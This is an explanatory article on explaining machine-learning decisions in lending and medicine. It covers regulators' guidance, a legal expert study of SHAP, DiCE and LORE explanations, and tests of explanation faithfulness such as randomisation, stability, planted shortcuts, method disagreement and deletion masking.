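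The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in circulars in 2022 and 2023. The first said that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. The second gave an example close to the nurse's case, in which an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. Telling her that her projected income is insufficient would probably not comply. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation itself.

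Attention maps are of little help in writing reason codes, which have to name a factor in words. A lender that used a transformer to read bank statements would still have to work out what the highlighted entries had in common and whether they had changed the result.

### Banking supervisors and medical regulators

Supervisors mostly care whether a bank understands and controls its own models. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, covers AI models in its guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It expects institutions to manage each model in proportion to its risk. Under such an approach, a bank might use SHAP values as evidence about a model, alongside data checks and monitoring, without sending them to a customer.

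In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, considers how supervisors could treat models that perform well but are hard to explain. It is open to accepting less explainability in exchange for better performance if a bank properly assesses and manages the risks. Rudin's proposal is much stricter and would forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs equally well.

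Explanation is also secondary to other information in guidance on medical devices. In 2024, regulators in the US, Canada and the UK jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow them without supplying a heatmap. A hospital that receives one still needs the performance figures, because Jabbour and colleagues found that image explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

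Patients can rarely rely on Article 22 of the GDPR when a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, because that decision is not solely automated. This would be different if a hospital let a classifier reject referrals without anyone looking at them.

### Legal experts look at four explanations

Whether a court would accept a SHAP chart remains largely a matter of opinion. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) approached about 30 specialists in AI and data protection law for their opinions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

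The participants took the role of a bank's internal legal adviser. The bank used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict credit risk from German data, with an accuracy of 81.5%. It had refused one customer correctly and another by mistake. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the single decision:

- a SHAP chart for the customer;
- DiCE, which shows altered versions of the customer's data that would have led to approval;
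- LORE, which gives one rule that explains the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

The table summarises how the participants judged them under the GDPR.

| Explanation | Clear to an average customer? | Gives the reasons? | Helps her contest the refusal? | Shows whether it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | No | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | Evenly split | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | No |
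| DiCE | Mostly no | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | Evenly split | No | No or unsure | Mixed |

State and colleagues conclude that they cannot say that any of the four complies with the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand, and several preferred plain text to charts. They generally wanted local explanations more than global ones, although some suggested combining the two. One expert suspected the chart of the whole model was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a current account would improve the chance of a loan.

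One participant thought DiCE would please customers because it told them how to improve their creditworthiness, but that it did not help assess the risk of discrimination. This gap is serious because a statement that a higher income would have led to approval can be true whether or not the lender also treats nurses worse than other people.

The experts gave much the same answers for the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This makes sense, because an applicant who asks for an explanation doesn't yet know whether the refusal was a mistake. Most of the experts also thought that people need the same information whether a decision goes for or against them, though one would demand less after a favourable decision.

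With nine questionnaires, a "small majority" may be a margin of one or two people, and only four participants judged LORE. The participants also saw something close to the software's raw output, with a short description, and a lender could improve on that by rewriting it. The study is stronger evidence that a raw SHAP chart makes a poor letter to a customer than that SHAP values can't be the basis of a good one.

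### Does an explanation let people contest a decision?

One expert thought that customers could use a SHAP chart to contest a refusal "even if they do not understand the explanation", because it would show them where to ask further questions. Another objected that the arguments people would want to make mostly do not appear in such explanations. Both had a point, because a customer can use a list of factors to start a complaint but may need other arguments to win it.

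Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call a decision contestable if the person affected has information that gives them sufficient grounds to demand its withdrawal. They distinguish this from recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Advising a loan applicant to save another €10,000 gives her recourse but no grounds for saying that the lender was wrong to refuse her.

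The case for counterfactuals comes mainly from Wachter and colleagues, who proposed them for automated decisions in 2017. According to Huang and Grote, Wachter's group argued that knowing the key factors in a decision could help people contest it, and so protect them more than the GDPR was expected to. Counterfactuals are easy to compute, work for any model and do not require the company to reveal its code. Even children can reason about what would have happened if something had been different, whereas critics of other methods say that lay people lack the statistical knowledge to interpret those methods.

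Huang and Grote are more pessimistic. They examined the ways an automated decision can go wrong and asked whether a counterfactual would reveal the fault. They consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data or the computation. If a clerk enters an applicant's debts as €30,000 instead of €3,000, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an extra €10,000 of income would have led to approval, and she would never learn about the mistake.

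A SHAP-based letter might work better here, but only if it includes the value as well as the attribution. "Debts of €30,000: 20 points" would alert her at once, while "debts: 20 points" would not. She can also ask for the data. As the CJEU pointed out in the phone contract case, the right to check the accuracy of personal data is separate from the right to an explanation of the logic, so a lender should send both the data and the explanation.

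Faults in the model are harder for one person to detect. An applicant cannot tell from her own letter that the lender refuses nurses more often than others with the same finances, because she would need data on many applicants. Huang and Grote assign such faults to justification, which requires developers and institutions to show that the model is reliable and fair. Under contestability, the person affected has to find the error.

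They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals by querying the model a limited number of times. An applicant would no longer depend on the one alternative the lender chose to show her. Limiting queries might also address a worry experts raised with State and colleagues, that outsiders could use explanations to reconstruct a lender's model.

The nurse would still need to know what to ask. With five queries, she would probably try a higher income, lower debts and a smaller loan, but she would not think to change the time on the form. A faithful list of SHAP values would put the time at the top, and one query would then show that the bank would have approved the same application at noon.

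## Tests of an explanation before it is relied on

The nurse could use a list of SHAP values that ranks the time of her application first, but she cannot check that the list is faithful. The bank has the model, so it can check this by testing the explanation method before anyone relies on it. Most of the tests need no expert opinion. Failing a test is usually a good reason to investigate or reject the method, but passing one often shows less than it seems to.

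### Randomising the model

One easy test is to break the model on purpose and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change completely.

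Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. A radiologist might approve of such a map because it follows the outline of a tumour, even though it would look almost the same for a network that had learned nothing.

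For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions. When they ignored the signs, the shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

An attribution map can look similar after a model's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the pixel's value and a neutral value, here 0. If four pixels have values of 0, 0, 8 and 9, learned weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 give attributions of 0, 0, 4 and 3.6. Random weights of −0.3, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −4.8 and 4.5. Both maps are blank on the left and strong on the right because a blank pixel gets zero whatever its weight. The main difference is that the third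 pixel's attribution changes from positive to negative.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, so that the networks could only memorise them, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A lender could do the same with boosted trees by shuffling the default labels of past borrowers. Exact SHAP values should pass such tests almost automatically, because the software calculates them from the model's outputs. The tests are more useful for methods that use a network's internal workings.

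Passing the randomisation test doesn't help anyone choose between methods if they all pass, as happened in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021). A pass also shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. The map could still rank the patches in the wrong order. The large changes after randomisation reported in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore don't show that its maps highlight what the model really sees, although the paper takes them as a sign that they do.

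### Repeating the explanation after a small change

Another check is to alter the input slightly and compute the explanation again. If an applicant's debts rise from €3,000 to €3,010 and her risk score stays the same, the main reason given for refusing her should not change. For methods that use random sampling, such as KernelSHAP, the bank should first repeat the explanation on identical data to measure the random variation.

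An explanation should change when the prediction changes substantially. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so, as Günther and colleagues point out, they can be stable only where the model is. If ten SHAP values each change by at most 0.01, the prediction can change by at most 0.10, so a jump of 0.30 requires larger changes in the SHAP values. The bank should record changes in both the prediction and the explanation, and worry most when only the explanation changes. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that alter gradient-based maps but not the prediction, using image changes too small for people to notice.

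An explanation can also be stable because it ignores the input. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps for classifiers that sort defects on silicon wafers. They rotated and shifted each wafer image slightly, added noise and measured how similar the heatmaps remained, with 1 meaning identical. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet averaged 0.89, compared with 0.85 for attention rollout on a vision transformer.

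Grad-CAM's maps hardly depended on where the defects were. On another convolutional network, a ResNet, they showed nearly the same bright patch in the upper left corner for all nine classes of wafer. A stability score doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, so a bank could get a perfect score by giving every refused applicant the same reason, such as high debts.

### Planting a known shortcut

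Developers can test whether an explanation method can find a shortcut by training a copy of the model on data that contain one. For a complaint classifier, they could add a harmless reference code to most of the letters labelled "complaint" and to few of the others. After training, they remove the code from new letters to check whether the score falls. If it does, a faithful explanation should rank the code near the top. Sarpong and Commey consider this test especially useful for text, where many shortcuts are single words or standard phrases that developers can insert and check.

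The developers also need a copy of the model trained without the shortcut. Suppose a method lists the code among its top five words for 95 of 100 letters with the model trained on the shortcut, and for 5 of 100 with the clean copy. An auditor could then take the code's appearance seriously. If the clean copy's figure were 60, the method would raise too many false alarms for an auditor to rely much on it.

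*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) applied a similar design to images containing both a shape and a digit. One model learned to identify the shape and another the digit, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test. The paper argues that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images and the task, so Adebayo and colleagues' results do not prove that guided backpropagation is useless for all images and tasks.

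A planted shortcut gives the bank a known right answer, which it rarely has. But the result applies only to the copy of the model and to that kind of shortcut. An explanation method that finds a reference code may miss a grainy texture spread over a whole scan. The test also requires retraining, which a hospital usually can't do with a vendor's model.

### Comparing two methods

Many practitioners check one explanation against another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

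The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into measures. Suppose SHAP ranks an applicant's late payments first, debts second and the hour of application third, while LIME ranks debts first, late payments second and income third. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that appear in both lists, which is 2/3 here. *Rank agreement* counts only features in the same position in both lists, so it is 0. A lender that prints two reasons would print the same two with either method, but a lender that prints only the main reason would print a different one depending on the method.

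One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only with the first. The interviewee was using an explanation's plausibility to judge its faithfulness to the model. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements between explanations, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way of resolving them.

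Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output, such as the probability or the log-odds, and use the same features. The analyst then compares the background data and how each method handles absent features, and finally reruns each method with more samples to measure its error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement, because until then the methods may be measuring different things.

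Agreement between methods needs the same scrutiny, because two methods can share an error. If SHAP and integrated gradients both use a baseline of zero, neither will attribute a refusal to a lack of savings. Some methods are also nearly the same calculation. DeepLIFT, for example, approaches integrated gradients when the changes in the input are small, so agreement between them adds little evidence that either is right.

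*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control when they train a model. If they train for agreement, high agreement is partly a result of that training. Agreement is more informative when the developers did not train for it and the methods rest on different assumptions, because a shared error is then less likely to have caused it.

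### How masking changes a deletion test

A deletion test measures the model's response directly, which seems to avoid these problems, but someone still has to decide what replaces the deleted part. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) examined this choice with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant.

The study compared seven saliency methods and four ways of hiding patches of the scan. Two of the hiding methods, black masking and white masking, used values far outside the range of any test scan. A third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, stops the transformer from using the hidden patch, so no artificial values enter the calculation.

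The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for the five methods that produce a separate map for each class. Grad-SAM and GMAR also weight attention by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
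| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking scored 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. Under attention masking, the best score was 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. The gap is probably smaller under black masking because black patches look so unlike a real scan that the model's confidence drops wherever they appear. A hospital that ran only the black-masking test might conclude that none of the maps was worth using.

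Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings of methods depend strongly on the test, but their masking results support a narrower claim. Gradient-weighted attention and Grad-CAM took the top two places in all four versions of the masking test, though they changed places, and HiResCAM always came last. The distance from chance changed most. The order of the weaker methods is also uncertain, because GMAR scores 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another for what appears to be the same test.

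The researchers compared all seven methods only under attention masking. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413 (lower is better), both well behind the leaders. These two give the same map for every class, so the researchers also averaged each of the other methods' maps over the classes. Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which suggests that much of its lead came from information about the class. Such information is useful to a doctor who wants to know why the model chose "malignant" over "benign".

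The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because faithfulness concerns what a model does, whether right or wrong, but a better classifier might produce a different ranking. The study also found that most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, although their deletion scores differed considerably. A radiologist looking at those maps would have had little reason to prefer the more faithful ones.

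### Matching the method to the model

Jia and colleagues' audit of wafer inspection, published in May 2026, shows that a faithfulness score also depends on which explanation method is paired with which model. They used rollout maps for the vision transformer and Grad-CAM maps for the other three networks. One of those three, Swin, is also a transformer, but it keeps its information in a spatial grid that Grad-CAM can use.

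The table shows each network's accuracy, averaged over the classes, and its deletion scores. The first deletion column averages three training runs, and the others come from a single run.

| Network and its method | Accuracy | Own method, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Own method, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
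| Swin, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

When the test set pixels to zero, the least accurate network had by far the most faithful maps of the four pairs. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers explained every network with RISE, which suggests that most of it came from the explanation methods rather than the networks. RISE makes its maps by setting random parts of the image to zero, which may have helped it in a test that also uses zeros.

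When the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ResNet replaced the vision transformer in first place. They prefer zeros for wafers because zero is the background value in these images, whereas blurring may leave part of a defect visible. That is a good argument for wafers but not for loan data, where zero debt or zero income is meaningful.

In a smaller test on photographs of manufactured objects, with only one training run, rollout on a vision transformer had the worst deletion score of the four pairs of network and explanation method, 0.770. It also had the greatest overlap with the true defects, 0.244, compared with 0.141 or less for the others. A factory inspector who chose the map that best marked the defects would have picked the least faithful one by deletion score. Each score applies only to the pair tested, so an institution that changes its network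 or its explanation method needs to run the test again.

### One score for trust

Several proposals from 2026 try to turn such checks into a routine. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine two of them in a trust score:

trust = 0.5 × robustness + 0.5 × fidelity

Robustness is 1 minus the average change in the explanation when they add small random noise to the input. For fidelity, they replace the top-ranked features with their averages and calculate

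fidelity = 1 − |original score − new score| / original score

They repeat this for the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 of 83 features and average the results. On data about malnutrition in Madagascar, the trust score ranged from 0.640 for LIME on an XGBoost model to 0.871 for SHAP on a random forest restricted to simpler trees.

The fidelity formula is backwards because it gives a higher value when removing the top features changes the prediction less. If the model's score falls from 0.80 to 0.20 without those features, fidelity is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. If the score doesn't change, fidelity is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues describe a value near 1 as a sign that the top features matter, but their results fit the formula instead. For SHAP on the ordinary random forest, fidelity falls from 0.858 to 0.757 as they remove more features, as the formula implies when larger removals change the prediction more.

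The equal weights would be a problem even with a corrected formula, because they let stability make up, point for point, for a lack of faithfulness. An explanation that attributes every refusal to debts has a robustness of 1, so it would score at least 0.5 however little debts affected the model's output.

Similarly, in the study, SHAP gave every feature of the XGBoost model a value of zero for some cases. The researchers added a tiny constant to each value so that they could calculate robustness, which was 0.978. The trust score for SHAP on XGBoost was 0.799, higher than LIME's 0.756 on the ordinary random forest. If fidelity were reversed, so that larger shifts counted in an explanation's favour, SHAP on XGBoost would rank first among the twelve pairs, at 0.679, even though some of its explanations were all zeros.

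Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights requires judgement, and would give fidelity more weight where a regulator needs an accurate account of the model. A bank would do better to set a separate minimum for each measure and compare the explanation's fidelity with that of a random ranking. The study is small, with 253 records and 30 test cases per audit.

### A checklist and explanation cards

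Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. Its ten items fall into three groups:

- the question: the model and the output it explains, what counts as a feature and how the display alters the values, and the background data;
- the method: how it handles absent features, how it samples, which axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error;
- the evidence: a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

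The worked example is a boosted-tree credit model with 14 features. The lender uses marginal sampling from 1,000 past records and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. An expert acting for a refused applicant could use these details to recalculate the SHAP values or ask how conditional sampling would change them.

The checklist requires disclosure but sets no pass marks. The example reports an error of 0.012 on one faithfulness measure but doesn't give a random explanation's score for comparison. It also reports a test with random weights, although it isn't clear what a lender should randomise in a model made of trees. None of the ten items is a test with a planted shortcut, and a lender could complete them all for a model that refuses people who apply at night.

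*Explanation cards*, proposed by Günther and colleagues in June 2026, tell the person who receives an explanation which conclusions they can draw from it. Their loan example, which uses old German data, tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount will also work, provided she doesn't open a current account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision.

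Another card, for a doctor, explains a prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. It plots the age SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. The software then varies each patient's age, keeping their other data fixed, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines. The doctor can use the plot to estimate the effect of age only if the lines are close together. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's own predicted risk falls, because the effect of age depends on other features.

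The cards address the most common misreading of SHAP values, that they show what a change would do, and leave the work of preventing it to the provider. They are the most useful of the three proposals for a customer, but the loan example uses a single decision tree, whose rules directly give the range in which the advice holds. Finding that range for hundreds of boosted trees would be harder. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether the cards reduce misreadings to future user studies.

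A card also depends on its writer's honesty. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have built models whose explanations conceal what the models use, so a developer's own explanation is not independent evidence. A bank that buys a classifier therefore needs its own staff or an outside auditor to run the checks on cases the developer did not choose.
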